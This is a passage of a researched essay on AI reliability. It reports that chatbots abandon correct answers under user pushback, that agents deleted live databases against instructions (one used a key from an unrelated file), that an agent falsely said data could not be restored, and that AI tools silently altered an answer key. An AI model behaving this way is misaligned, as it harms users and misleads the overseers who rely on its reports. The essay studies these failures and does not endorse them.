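| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 8%, 9% | 77 | 19%, 14% |

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced the first three models, so the figures are a poor guide to what their current systems do. But they show that a model can keep most of its right answers under one form of pushback and abandon many more under another. GPT-5.2 abandoned half its right answers after a mild question but far fewer after a flat contradiction, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned more after the contradiction than after the question. A test that used only one of these challenges would therefore have made one of the two models look reliable.

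When told "You are wrong!", Llama 4 Scout changed a larger share of its correct answers to wrong ones than of its wrong answers to correct ones. Its overall accuracy still rose because it had started with so many wrong answers. Its initial accuracy was 36.5 per cent, below its threshold of about 42 per cent.

The small changes may be random variation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost nine correct answers and gained ten after "Are you sure?", which could easily happen if someone asked hard questions twice without expressing doubt. The experiment did not include that comparison. Random variation cannot explain the large falls, however, because it would not turn 72 right answers wrong and only six wrong answers right.

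The researchers also asked each model how confident it was, from 1 to 100, and added that figure to its score if the answer was right or subtracted it if the answer was wrong. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13,795, but a model with the same 169 right answers could have scored 13,800 by giving 100 every time. Its score is therefore no evidence that it was more confident when it was right, although the researchers describe it as the best at matching its confidence to its accuracy. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than they could have by giving the same figure every time, so they must have been more confident on average in their right answers than in their wrong ones. They still abandoned many of their right answers.

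### How much the model may write

Lee tested whether models do better under pushback if they have room to reason. Four small open models, three from the Qwen3 family and OLMo-2 7B, answered multiple-choice questions and then read, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Lee limited the length of the reply, measured in tokens (pieces of text, each a word or part of one), before requiring a final answer. These are the results for two of the models on a broad test of knowledge:

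| Model | Limit on reply | Cave rate | Correction rate | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |

With the short limit, the models often had to answer before they had finished reasoning. The longer limit changed the cave rate by a few points at most, but it doubled or tripled the correction rate. Lee concludes that tests with short replies mostly hide the good that pushback can do.

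The doubt itself may have contributed little to that benefit. The models had to give their first answer as a single letter with no reasoning, so the challenge was also their first chance to reason through the question. They might have improved as much if they had reasoned at the start. In Saadat and Nemzer's experiment, the models corrected only 9 to 23 per cent of their wrong answers after being asked "Are you sure?" That may be closer to what happens with a chatbot that has already reasoned, though the two experiments used different questions and models.

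Doubt did not always help, even with long replies. On a set of school science questions, OLMo-2 was right 76.6 per cent of the time, above its threshold of 74.2, so the formula predicts a small loss. Its accuracy fell by 1.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance. OLMo-2 also opened most of its replies with a concession such as "You're right" but changed its answer far less often, so a user who read only the first line would often have misjudged whether the answer had changed.

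Lee also tried to stop the models from caving. An instruction not to change an answer without a reason had no measurable effect on Qwen3-4B. Adding a pattern to the model's internal activity did stop it from caving, at least when it had to answer without reasoning. The cave rate fell from 6.1 per cent to zero, but the correction rate also fell, from 13.8 to 1.5 per cent, and accuracy stayed the same. A developer who measured only the cave rate would have counted this as a success, although the model had become less likely to change its answers whether they were right or wrong.

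### Arguments for a wrong answer

"Are you sure?" contains no argument, so a model that changes its answer may be responding to the user's evident displeasure. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, tried to remove the displeasure and keep the argument. Their method had these steps:

1. They instructed a model to write an argument for a wrong option in a multiple-choice question.
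2. In a new conversation, they asked the model the same question without the argument.
3. If it answered correctly, they showed it the argument, with a remark that this reasoning supported another choice.
4. They asked the question again.

The models abandoned between 17.5 and 97.3 per cent of their right answers:

| Model | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.8% |
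| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% |

OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.1, and the two Llama models were already old. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning modes, so the rates might be lower in ordinary use.

The length of the argument made little difference on average. One-sentence arguments changed 48.4 per cent of the answers, and ten-sentence arguments changed 50.2 per cent. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single sentence was enough 97 per cent of the time, so its content is unlikely to have mattered much. A comparison with an irrelevant sentence would have shown whether any argument was needed, as the empty reason did in the photocopier experiment. Every model changed its answer more often when told that it had written the argument itself in an earlier conversation. The increase was 7 percentage points on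 average and nearly 19 for Qwen3.5-4B.

All the arguments in the experiment supported wrong answers, so a model that never changed its mind would have had a perfect score. But a reasonable adviser should change its mind in response to a good argument. *Who Flips?* measures k but not c, so to apply the threshold, researchers would also have to show models good arguments after wrong answers.

### When the reasoning stays right

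Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) found in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* that a model often changes its answer without first rejecting the old one in its chain of thought. They asked a model a question and then challenged it eight times, with expressions of doubt, appeals to experts or to majority opinion, and suggestions of wrong answers. None of the challenges contained new evidence. A second program read the model's chain of thought and recorded which answer the reasoning reached.

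In one case, a user asked Qwen3-32B where in the throat tonsillar tissue is commonly found, and it correctly chose the space between two folds. The user then asked "Are you sure?" The model went through the options again in its chain of thought and concluded that its first choice was correct, but it told the user that the answer was "at all three sites".

On a set of 700 general-knowledge questions, Qwen3-32B's chain of thought still reached the right answer in 51 per cent of the cases where its final answer first went wrong. With its reasoning mode switched off, the text before the final answer was still right in only 13 per cent of such cases. The figure was 53 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on a harder set of questions. It was about 20 per cent for Gemma 4 31B, which ran without its reasoning mode.

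Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning creates the gap between what a model works out and what it answers. Their figures also allow a kinder reading. Qwen3-32B gave way on about 12 per cent of questions with reasoning and 30 per cent without. Multiplying these out gives the following:

| Qwen3-32B | Answer gave way, reasoning still right | Answer gave way along with the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
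| Reasoning on | 6% | 6% |
| Reasoning off | 4% | 26% |

So reasoning prevented most of the cases in which the model's own argument led it to a wrong answer. The cases in which the reasoning was right and the answer wrong increased only slightly, but they now made up half of a much smaller total.

Replacing the final answer with the one the reasoning reached is not a reliable fix. When Li and colleagues tried a version of this on the multiple-choice questions, it did more harm than good, because reasoning written under pressure also discusses the wrong option the user suggested. A person can still learn something by reading the chain of thought, if the chatbot displays it. In the tonsil case, it contained the argument against the model's final answer.

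### Giving way on climate science

Researchers for the UNESCO and University College London report also challenged 15 models on climate questions they had answered correctly, first with simple disagreement, then with a claim of expertise, and then with invented evidence. Every model changed some of its correct answers, Global Issues reports, and some went on to endorse claims such as "carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change". Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure, according to *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026).

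About eight in ten of the changes came at the first objection. If all the answers were right to begin with, the models abandoned about a third of them in total, and about a quarter at the first objection. Accuracy could not have risen, because the researchers challenged only right answers.

It is hard to say which current systems this applies to. Illingworth (2026) points out in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* that the report names only two of the 15 models and gives no separate results for any of them. Illingworth ran a similar test on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, using three false claims about climate change and the same three kinds of pressure. None of the systems changed its answer at the first objection. Claude and Gemini began every reply by repeating that the claim was false. The free version of ChatGPT stopped saying so in five of its nine conversations, four of them after Illingworth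 claimed to be a climate scientist.

Twenty-seven conversations about three well-known falsehoods are too little evidence to overturn a much larger study, but they suggest that the average for 15 mostly unnamed models poorly predicts what any one chatbot will do.

### Two arguments for opposite answers

Suppose a lending model advises a loan officer to refuse a loan because the repayments would take half the applicant's income. The officer replies that this doesn't seem right. The model agrees and advises approving the loan because the applicant has never missed a payment. The officer now has two fluent arguments for opposite answers, and every statement in both may be true.

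The reversal alone does not refute the first argument. If the second reply identifies a mistake, such as a debt counted twice, the officer can check the file and discard the first argument if the mistake is real. But if it only lists points on the other side, the first argument is as good as it was before she spoke, and she still has to decide whether a clean record outweighs the heavy repayments.

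The applicant's income and payment record were the same both times, so they cannot by themselves explain why the advice changed. The change came from the officer's remark, the further reasoning it prompted, or chance. A faithful answer to "Why lend now, when you said refuse before?" would have to mention whichever of these it was, rather than cite only the payment record.

She also can't assume that the second answer is the more considered one. Take the model that abandons 10 per cent of its right answers and corrects 40 per cent of its wrong ones, and suppose it can answer only "lend" or "refuse". If it starts out right 90 per cent of the time, it changes 13 answers in 100, and 9 of those were right to begin with. If it starts out right 60 per cent of the time, it changes 22, and 16 of the new answers are right. So when the model changes its answer, she should prefer the first answer in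 one case and the second in the other. To choose, she needs to know how accurate the system is on loans like this one, which she can't learn from the conversation.

She could doubt the second answer as well. If the model switches back, its answer depends on her last remark and is little use as advice, though she can still check the facts in both arguments. The quality of the writing won't help her decide which answer is right, because the models in *Who Flips?* could usually argue for a wrong option when asked.

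Moral verdicts are even harder to assess, because cave and correction rates can only be calculated when the correct answers are known. If a model drops its judgement about the careful borrower and her postcode when a user objects, it may have given way to pressure or accepted a good point. Researchers could test whether a relevant argument changes the model's verdict more often than disagreement alone, and could also have users object to the opposite verdict. If the model abandoned either verdict equally often, whether or not users gave an argument, it would be doing little more than repeating their opinions.

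## Can a system account for its own mistake?

After an AI system makes a mistake, people ask it what went wrong. They may want to repair the damage, prevent a repeat or hear the system admit the fault. A language model will nearly always give an explanation. Parts of it may be accurate, because the model can reread the conversation, but other parts may be guesses stated just as confidently.

### Three systems and what they could know

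In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a company whose tools write and run code. The agent deleted his live database even though he had told it not to change anything. It then told him he could not restore the data. Lemkin tried Replit's restore function anyway, and it worked.

In August 2025, the social network X briefly suspended the account of its chatbot, Grok. When users asked why, Grok gave conflicting answers. In some replies it blamed its posts accusing Israel and the United States of genocide in Gaza, and in others it blamed a technical bug or wrong answers that users had reported. Elon Musk, X's owner, wrote that the suspension was a mistake and that Grok did not know why it had happened.

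In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Crane, the founder, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test copy of the software when it found that a login credential did not match. It took a digital key from an unrelated file and used it to delete a block of storage that held the customers' data. When Crane asked why, the agent replied that it had guessed when it should have checked. It quoted two of its rules and concluded, "I violated every principle I was given". Railway, which hosted the database, had recovered the data by 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026).

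What these systems told people can be sorted by where it could have come from:

| System | Could read in its records | Could infer | Could not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent | The commands it had run, and the instruction to change nothing | That the restore function would not bring back a database (wrong) | That it had "panicked", as it told Lemkin |
| Grok | Its own posts, and users' theories about the suspension, if it searched for them | That a post had broken X's rules, or that there was a bug | Why X had suspended it |
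| PocketOS's agent | Its rules, its command, and the fact that nobody had asked for a deletion | That it had expected to delete only test data | What in the model led it to delete the storage and not ask first |

The middle column causes the most trouble, because a person would usually mark such statements as guesses. Replit's agent could have told Lemkin that it doubted the restore function would work but that he should try it anyway. If he had believed its actual answer, he might have given up on data he could recover in minutes.

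The PocketOS agent's reply looks like the most reliable of these accounts, since so much of it came from the session itself. But the rule it quoted about destructive commands applied to git, a program that tracks versions of code, and the agent had not used git to delete the storage. The agent applied the rule anyway, arguing that deleting a database was far worse than anything named in the rule. The reply that Crane prints also leaves out the key from the unrelated file, which the agent needed to delete anything, although its use of the key would have been in its records.

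It is harder to tell where the agent got its claim that it had expected to delete only test data. If it had written down that expectation before running the command, it could have read it afterwards. Crane's post includes no such reasoning, so the agent may have inferred what it must have assumed, as an outsider could. Crane nevertheless presents the whole reply as an admission on the record. The Verge, in *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"*, instead advised caution about details that came from the chatbot itself.

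### How people press for an account

In *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, Erdal (2025) examined what users do when they can see that a chatbot is wrong. Erdal searched the WildChat collection for conversations in which a user pursued a factual error over several turns, found 24 and analysed six in detail. All six took place between April and June 2023, with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The users pressed the chatbot in these ways:

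- They contradicted it. One user corrected its account of a Canadian court case three times, and finally pasted in 175 words of accurate information.
- They asked questions whose answers they knew. A user who had opened a web page that the chatbot claimed to quote asked it for the full passage, and it produced text that was not on the page.
- They proposed a cause. A user who had caught a wrong asteroid number asked, "did you hallucinate?"
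- They complained. After three dead links, a user told the chatbot that "having a robot" was supposed to make life easier.

In response to the complaint, the chatbot suggested that the link had changed since it last checked. A human assistant might well have given that excuse, but the chatbot had never checked any link.

A question with a known answer is probably the most useful of these, because the user can check the reply. But it tests only what the system can produce, not why the earlier answer was wrong. Contradicting the system mainly produces apologies. In the court case, the chatbot apologised for each error the user pointed out, then repeated some of them in its corrected version. When the user later asked for a rewrite that left out the family, the chatbot removed a false statement about the parents without apologising. So the apologies depended on how the user worded the request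 and did not show that the model had found its mistake.

A model is likely to accept a cause the user proposes because that cause is already in the text it is replying to, so it doesn't need to look for another. The user also seems to believe the explanation, and models often defer to users' opinions. The model rarely has a record that would contradict it, since its records show what it wrote but seldom why.

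One user began a conversation by pasting in a long prompt that told the chatbot to make up answers when it did not know them. After receiving several web addresses that did not work, the user asked, "Are these fake websites you made?" The chatbot said that they were and apologised for misleading the user, who took this as a confession of deliberate deceit. The chatbot could infer from the prompt that it had invented the addresses, but it had no similar basis for saying that it had intended to mislead.

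Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, give a similar example. Google's Gemini wrote a story about a male surgeon, and the user asked why it had assumed the surgeon was a man. Gemini replied that the user was absolutely right and that it had shown a "subconscious bias". This explanation may be roughly correct, but the user's question had already suggested it.

Models do not always accept a suggested explanation for a mistake. GPT-4 denied having hallucinated the asteroid number, apparently because it took the word to mean a human experience. Erdal points out that GPT-4's training data ended in 2021, before most people used "hallucination" for errors of this kind. When questioned further, the model suggested that it might have mixed up two pieces of information, which is a sensible guess. A few conversations with old models cannot show how often models accept a suggested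 cause. A user could test a particular model by copying the conversation and proposing a different cause in each copy. If the model agrees in one copy that it confused two asteroids and in the other that it repeated a misprint, its agreement is not evidence for either cause.

### Explaining an error after hearing the answer

Brianne Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, collected explanations of the same error on a larger scale. Three people had answered the questions "What is happiness? Are you happy?" by hand, for extra credit in a biology exam. A 17-year-old boy wrote formally that happiness has numerous interpretations and that he was unsure if he was happy. A woman of 28 listed her home, food and car, and a man of 45 wanted season tickets for an ice hockey team. Lee asked six models to match the answers to the writers' ages and genders and rate their confidence.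 In 603 sessions, she then told the model who had written each answer and asked what had led it to its choices.

Random matching would get a third of the answers right on average. The table shows the models' results when they had no information about where the texts came from, alongside how often their later explanations used "stereotype" or a related word.

| Model | Matched correctly | Average stated confidence | Explanations that mentioned stereotypes |
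|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 (19%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 (19%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 (14%) |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 (4%) |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 (2%) |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 (60%) |

DeepSeek V4 named the bias far more often than any other model. In one explanation, it acknowledged treating enthusiasm for sport as a sign of youth. It also opened 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user. Yet it was, narrowly, both the least accurate model and the most confident. Lee concludes that how well a model diagnoses its own mistakes does not correspond to how well it judges.

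The study does not establish why DeepSeek could explain its errors but not avoid them, but the two tasks are quite different. To match the answers correctly, a model has to avoid assuming that formal writing comes from older people. To explain an error, it can compare its choices with the correct ages, which it has now been given, and most readers could then name the stereotype too. DeepSeek also had more errors to explain than the best models did, but that cannot be the whole reason, because GPT-4o made about as many and hardly ever mentioned stereotypes. DeepSeek may have learned a more self-critical style.

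The general conclusion also depends heavily on this one model. Among the other five, the more accurate models mentioned stereotypes more often, perhaps because some were explaining how they had avoided one. The count only detects the word, so it can't show whether this is the reason.

DeepSeek's poor accuracy also does not make its diagnosis false. It attributed the boy's answer to one of the adults in 38 of 42 sessions, much as one would expect if it did associate formal writing with age. A person can likewise recognise a prejudice in herself and still act on it the next day. But Lee cautions that the study cannot show that DeepSeek failed to learn from its explanations, because nothing could carry over from one session to the next. To test that, a researcher would have to give the model another matching task in the same conversation, after the reveal. Lee used only three texts, chosen because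 they run against the stereotype, and had no human guesses for comparison, so the percentages are also weak evidence of how well these models judge age in general.

### What people want to hear

Users often get an apology along with the explanation. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, asked 162 people to choose between apologies to a fictional user called Alice. The chatbot had told her the wrong time for a booking, cited an article that did not exist, or suggested nursing and teaching when she said she liked solving problems in a team. Every apology ended with the same correction, but they differed in what came before it:

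- A rote apology was only "I'm sorry".
- An empathic apology mentioned the harm, such as the time a researcher might waste on a false citation.
- An explanatory apology gave a cause, such as writing from patterns in training data without checking.

Across 1,326 choices, people preferred explanatory apologies to empathic ones and empathic ones to rote ones. The results for the separate errors were less uniform:

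| Error | Order of preference | Statistically clear differences |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong booking time | Explanatory, empathic, rote | Between all three |
| Invented article | Explanatory, empathic, rote | None |
| Biased career advice | Empathic, explanatory, rote | Empathic ahead of both others |

Of the people who chose an explanatory apology, 51 per cent said they appreciated having an explanation, while 61 per cent of those who chose a rote one said they liked its brevity. The exception was the biased career advice, where people preferred an empathetic apology to an explanatory one (p = 0.001) and the explanatory one did no better than a bare "I'm sorry" (p = 0.33). The chatbot had blamed stereotypes in its training data, and some participants took this as an excuse. Overall, 12 per cent of those who rejected an explanatory apology complained of excuses or shifted blame. Others thought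 Alice was being oversensitive and no apology was necessary.

The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, and nobody had examined a model to check whether they were true. The one about the invented article would fit almost any false citation. People preferred it, which shows that they like to hear a cause. This gives developers a reason to have chatbots supply one whether or not the chatbot can identify the real cause. The participants were also judging someone else's minor inconvenience. Crane, whose customers had no record of the cars people were arriving to collect, might have cared more about whether the explanation was correct.

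### Can a chatbot apologise?

Magnus and colleagues argue that none of these replies is a real apology. They start from the philosopher Nick Smith's account of the weightiest kind, the "categorical" apology. Smith lists 12 features, including that the speaker accepts responsibility, feels something like sorrow or guilt, and undertakes not to repeat the wrong. Smith treats these as an ideal that ordinary apologies can fall short of, so the list alone doesn't rule chatbots out. The main argument is stronger and runs roughly like this:

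1. To apologise is to do something, namely to take responsibility for one's own act and commit oneself to behaving differently.
2. Only an agent with beliefs about itself, intentions and the ability to keep commitments can do this.
3. Chatbots have none of these.
4. So chatbots cannot apologise, whatever words they produce.

Philosophers disagree most about the third premise. Williams and Bayne, for instance, think the models behind advanced chatbots probably have internal states that are at least somewhat like beliefs. Magnus and colleagues doubt this, but reply that such beliefs might be enough for stating facts but not for apologising, which also requires attitudes about oneself as "I". Many chatbots can now carry information from one conversation to the next, which weakens the claim that they cannot keep a commitment. The reply is that better behaviour later would not show that the earlier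 apology expressed a change of heart.

Another approach is to treat a chatbot's words as a "quasi-apology". Some philosophers hold that a chatbot cannot really assert anything, but that users can sensibly treat its output as assertions, much as people use Orion's belt to find a star without believing in Orion. Magnus and colleagues answer that this pretence is useful for statements because people learn about the world from it, whereas pretending that a chatbot is sorry gives them only a fiction about the chatbot. However, they accept that apologies could become informative if chatbots apologised only when they had made a mistake, and more seriously for worse ones. Current chatbots don't meet that standard. When a user began a conversation by telling Microsoft's Copilot that its advice had cost them 130 dollars, it said it was really sorry, though it had no information about what the advice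 was or whether it had given any.

The three philosophers know of no scholar who argues that chatbots can apologise authentically, so the dispute is about whether something less than an apology is worth having. All three also worked on the experiment with Alice, which needed only words that people could imagine were an apology.

By their argument, the company can still apologize, because it can take responsibility and change what it does. The agent's confession after the PocketOS deletion didn't commit anyone to anything, but Railway altered its software so that anyone who deletes storage can undo the deletion for 48 hours.

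### What investigators can use instead

Logs are the obvious place to start looking for the cause of a mistake. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* describes the PocketOS case from Railway's side. The deletion request came with a valid key, so Railway's system carried it out at once, as it would have for any other program. The key gave access to the whole account. Crane had written that every Railway key could do everything. Abdelwahab explains that narrower keys existed, but concedes that the process for creating a key did not make the choice obvious. The recent backups, which Crane had believed were gone, only looked unavailable after the deletion, and Railway kept further copies at another site.

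None of this was in the agent's confession, and the agent had no access to much of it. Railway had a reputation to protect, but other people can check a log in a way that they cannot check a confession. Logs have limits too. Abdelwahab writes that the agent decided deletion was a reasonable step towards fixing something else, but the request doesn't show how the agent came to delete the storage, only that it did.

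Investigators can learn more about that by running the system again. They could rebuild the PocketOS test environment with dummy data, the same rules and the same mismatched credential, and then change one thing at a time. With invented results for 100 runs of each version, they might find this:

| Version | Runs in which the agent tried to delete the storage | Runs in which it succeeded |
|---|---|---|
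| As it was | 20 | 20 |
| Rule forbids all destructive commands, not only those in git | 4 | 4 |
| Key works only for managing web addresses | 19 | 0 |

The first row would show that the deletion was neither a fluke nor the agent's usual response. The wording of the rule would affect how often the agent tried to delete the storage, and the type of key would determine whether the attempt did harm. PocketOS would then have good reason to change both, whatever the agent said about its principles.

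Brianne Lee ran comparisons of this kind in her experiment. When the prompt mentioned that the three texts came from a community-college biology final, Claude Fable 5's accuracy fell from 94 to 69 per cent. When the prompt called them a written survey, its accuracy stayed at 94, so the mention of the college probably caused the drop. Lee also warned the models that writers may adapt their style to their readers. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 63 to 84 per cent, but DeepSeek's did not improve, even though DeepSeek readily blamed stereotypes afterwards.

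Repeated runs show what a system tends to do, but the original failure may have been unusual. The developer may also have changed or withdrawn the model by the time anyone investigates. Running Grok again could not have explained its suspension, because X made that decision. Grok's conflicting replies to repeated questions did show that it was guessing, but only X's records or staff could supply the reason.

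A system's account of its mistake can still suggest where to look. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had not read Railway's documentation, and an investigator could confirm that in a few minutes from a log of the session. If she has another AI system summarise the log, she will have to check the summary too. The AI tools that Lee used for coding and analysis invented a quotation and altered the answer key without mentioning it. Lee found both errors by checking the work by hand.

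## Why do systems seldom say "I don't know", and what can it mean?

When users asked Grok why X had suspended its account, it gave several conflicting explanations, though "I don't know" would have been accurate. A language model can write "I don't know" as easily as any other answer, but whether that answer is true depends on what the words mean.

### Four meanings

| What the reply means | A question | A reply | What would make it true |
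|---|---|---|---|
| The system lacks the answer | When is Adam Kalai's birthday? | I don't know his birthday | The model cannot get the date from its training or the conversation |
| The question has no answer as it stands | The vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram. How much should I give my dog? | I can't say without her weight | Nobody could work out the dose from what the user wrote |
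| The system cannot tell what produced its answer | Why did you advise refusing this loan? | I don't know what led me to that advice | The model has no usable information about the cause |
| Someone has told the system not to say | What pass mark does the bank use? | I'm not allowed to share that | The bank's instructions forbid it to answer |

Researchers use the term abstention for declining to answer because of a lack of knowledge or confidence, though some studies call this a refusal. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) use the dog's dose as an example in *AbstentionBench*, a collection of tests with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. Some of these questions have no agreed answer, rest on a false premise or depend on personal viewpoint. Others leave out a necessary detail or don't make clear what the user wants. The collection also includes questions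 about events after a model's training, but those fit the first row better because they have answers that the model lacks.

In the last row, "I don't know the pass mark" would be false if the bank had put the figure in the system's instructions. Test scores can hide the difference between withholding an answer and not having one. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI found that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity, where Anthropic's protective policies apply. Vals AI published one set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure.

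### Why guessing pays

For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of them, Adam Kalai of OpenAI, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

Kalai and colleagues trace such answers to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate an enormous body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model cannot work out one it has not learned. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the researchers expect the model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong at this stage, even if the text contains no errors.

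Later training could teach the model to decline to answer, but the tests that developers use to compare models discourage this. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. The first declines to answer the other 40, while the second guesses and gets 4 right. The second model scores 64 and the first scores 60, although the second also gave 36 wrong answers.

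The same reasoning applies to a single question. Let p be the model's chance of being right, and suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs k points. On average, answering earns

p − (1 − p)k.

If the model is 30 per cent confident and wrong answers lose no points, a guess scores 0.3 points on average, compared with 0 for abstaining. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, a guess scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 on average, so the model should abstain.

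A tester can therefore choose the confidence, t, above which answering is worthwhile. At exactly that confidence, answering and abstaining should earn the same:

t − (1 − t)k = 0, so k = t/(1 − t).

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 50 per cent, 3 points at 75 per cent and 9 points at 90 per cent. (The paper prints 2 for 75 per cent, which doesn't fit its own formula.) Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to adopt such penalties and to state the threshold in each question, just as the instructions for some human exams say that wrong answers lose marks.

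The argument shows convincingly that ordinary tests favour guessing, but not how much of models' guessing comes from these tests. Training on human feedback is another pressure to guess. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* that people were more satisfied with invented answers than with refusals.

Telling a model the threshold is not enough to make it abstain when it should. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave 12 versions of four small open models a scoring rule with the same effect, under which a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t, the threshold. At a threshold of 75 per cent, the models abstained on 20 per cent of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91 per cent. But with that line, raising the threshold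 from 50 to 90 per cent lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should never lower it. The threshold made little difference even when Moon told the models how likely their answer was to be right.

These models evidently responded to being offered a particular reply, not to the odds. Moon notes that four leading models tested for a later version of Kalai and colleagues' paper did abstain more as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 75 and 90 per cent, however, all four would have scored higher by never answering. The original argument concerns what models learn when developers pursue high scores, so this result does not refute it. But it suggests that adding a line to the exam instructions is not enough to make a model abstain when it should.

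### How familiarity can produce an invented answer

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes internal signals in Claude 3.5 Haiku that make it say it has too little information. These signals are active by default when someone asks a question. If the question is about something familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, other signals suppress them and the model answers. They stay active for a made-up name, Michael Batkin, so the model declines.

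When the researchers artificially activated the signals for a known answer, the model said fairly consistently that Michael Batkin plays chess. The same kind of error can happen without interference if the model recognises a name but knows little else about the person. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to suppress the default response of "I don't know", and the model then produced a plausible title.

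Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even for short requests. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models by a different method and found almost the reverse order. Early parts of the model pushed it towards answering, and later parts pushed it away from answering, often too weakly. On average, the models still leaned towards answering 27 per cent of unanswerable questions just before writing the first word.

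The two accounts may describe different models, but the questions also differed. Many of Nguyen and colleagues' questions were unanswerable because a necessary document was missing or nobody has settled the matter, so they could still contain familiar names. On Anthropic's account, the default would be likely to fail in those cases.

Both studies suggest that a model can contain information indicating that it doesn't know an answer, yet answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found a similar pattern in models trained to reason at length, which detected internally that a problem had no solution but did not report this. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small separate program to read the relevant parts of each model and decide whether it should answer. The program's decisions were right 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own tendency to answer or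 not, so better use of information already in the model could prevent some invented answers.

### How well can a model judge what it knows?

A model that writes "I don't know" may only be imitating how people respond to obscure questions. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, therefore tested how models used their knowledge rather than what they said about it, as psychologists do with animals. In the Delegate Game, a model first sees how well a teammate has done on a set of questions. It can then answer each new question itself or pass it to the teammate, and its goal is for the team to get as many right as possible. A model that can judge its own knowledge should keep the questions it would get right. Ackerman had already asked each model the same questions outside the game, and so largely knew which choices were right.

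Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the correlation between a model's choices to answer or delegate and its earlier results never exceeded 0.3, after allowing for clues such as a question's topic and length. If a model could answer half the questions correctly and delegated half, a correlation of 0.3 would mean that it could answer 65 per cent of the questions it kept and 35 per cent of those it delegated. It would do better than chance but still misjudge about one question in three.

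The models' choices followed their own uncertainty more closely. Where Ackerman could measure how evenly a model had spread its probabilities over the possible answers, the correlation with its choices reached nearly 0.5. One problem is that a model can be sure of a wrong answer, and then even a perfect reading of its confidence would mislead it. Some models hardly ever delegated, even to a teammate who had made no mistakes. This may be a habit from training rather than a failure to notice uncertainty. Newer models generally did better, though all the models date from 2024 and 2025.

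Models may be worse at judging how well they have just done. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study in which people and four chatbots estimated their scores before and after several tasks. Both were overconfident, but the people lowered their estimates after doing badly. Google's Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches. It identified fewer than one on average, but afterwards estimated that it had got more than 14 right.

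Longer reasoning does not reliably help models say "I don't know". Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and found that larger ones were hardly better at abstaining. On average, models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24 per cent less often than their counterparts without it. Some expressed doubt in their chain of thought and then gave a definite answer, or invented the missing detail. Those models are old now, but *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 models deciding whether a robot could carry out an instruction also abstained less often the more reasoning effort they were allowed. If training rewards a model for reaching an answer, as Kalai and colleagues argue, more reasoning may give it more chances to find one.

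### Saying it too often

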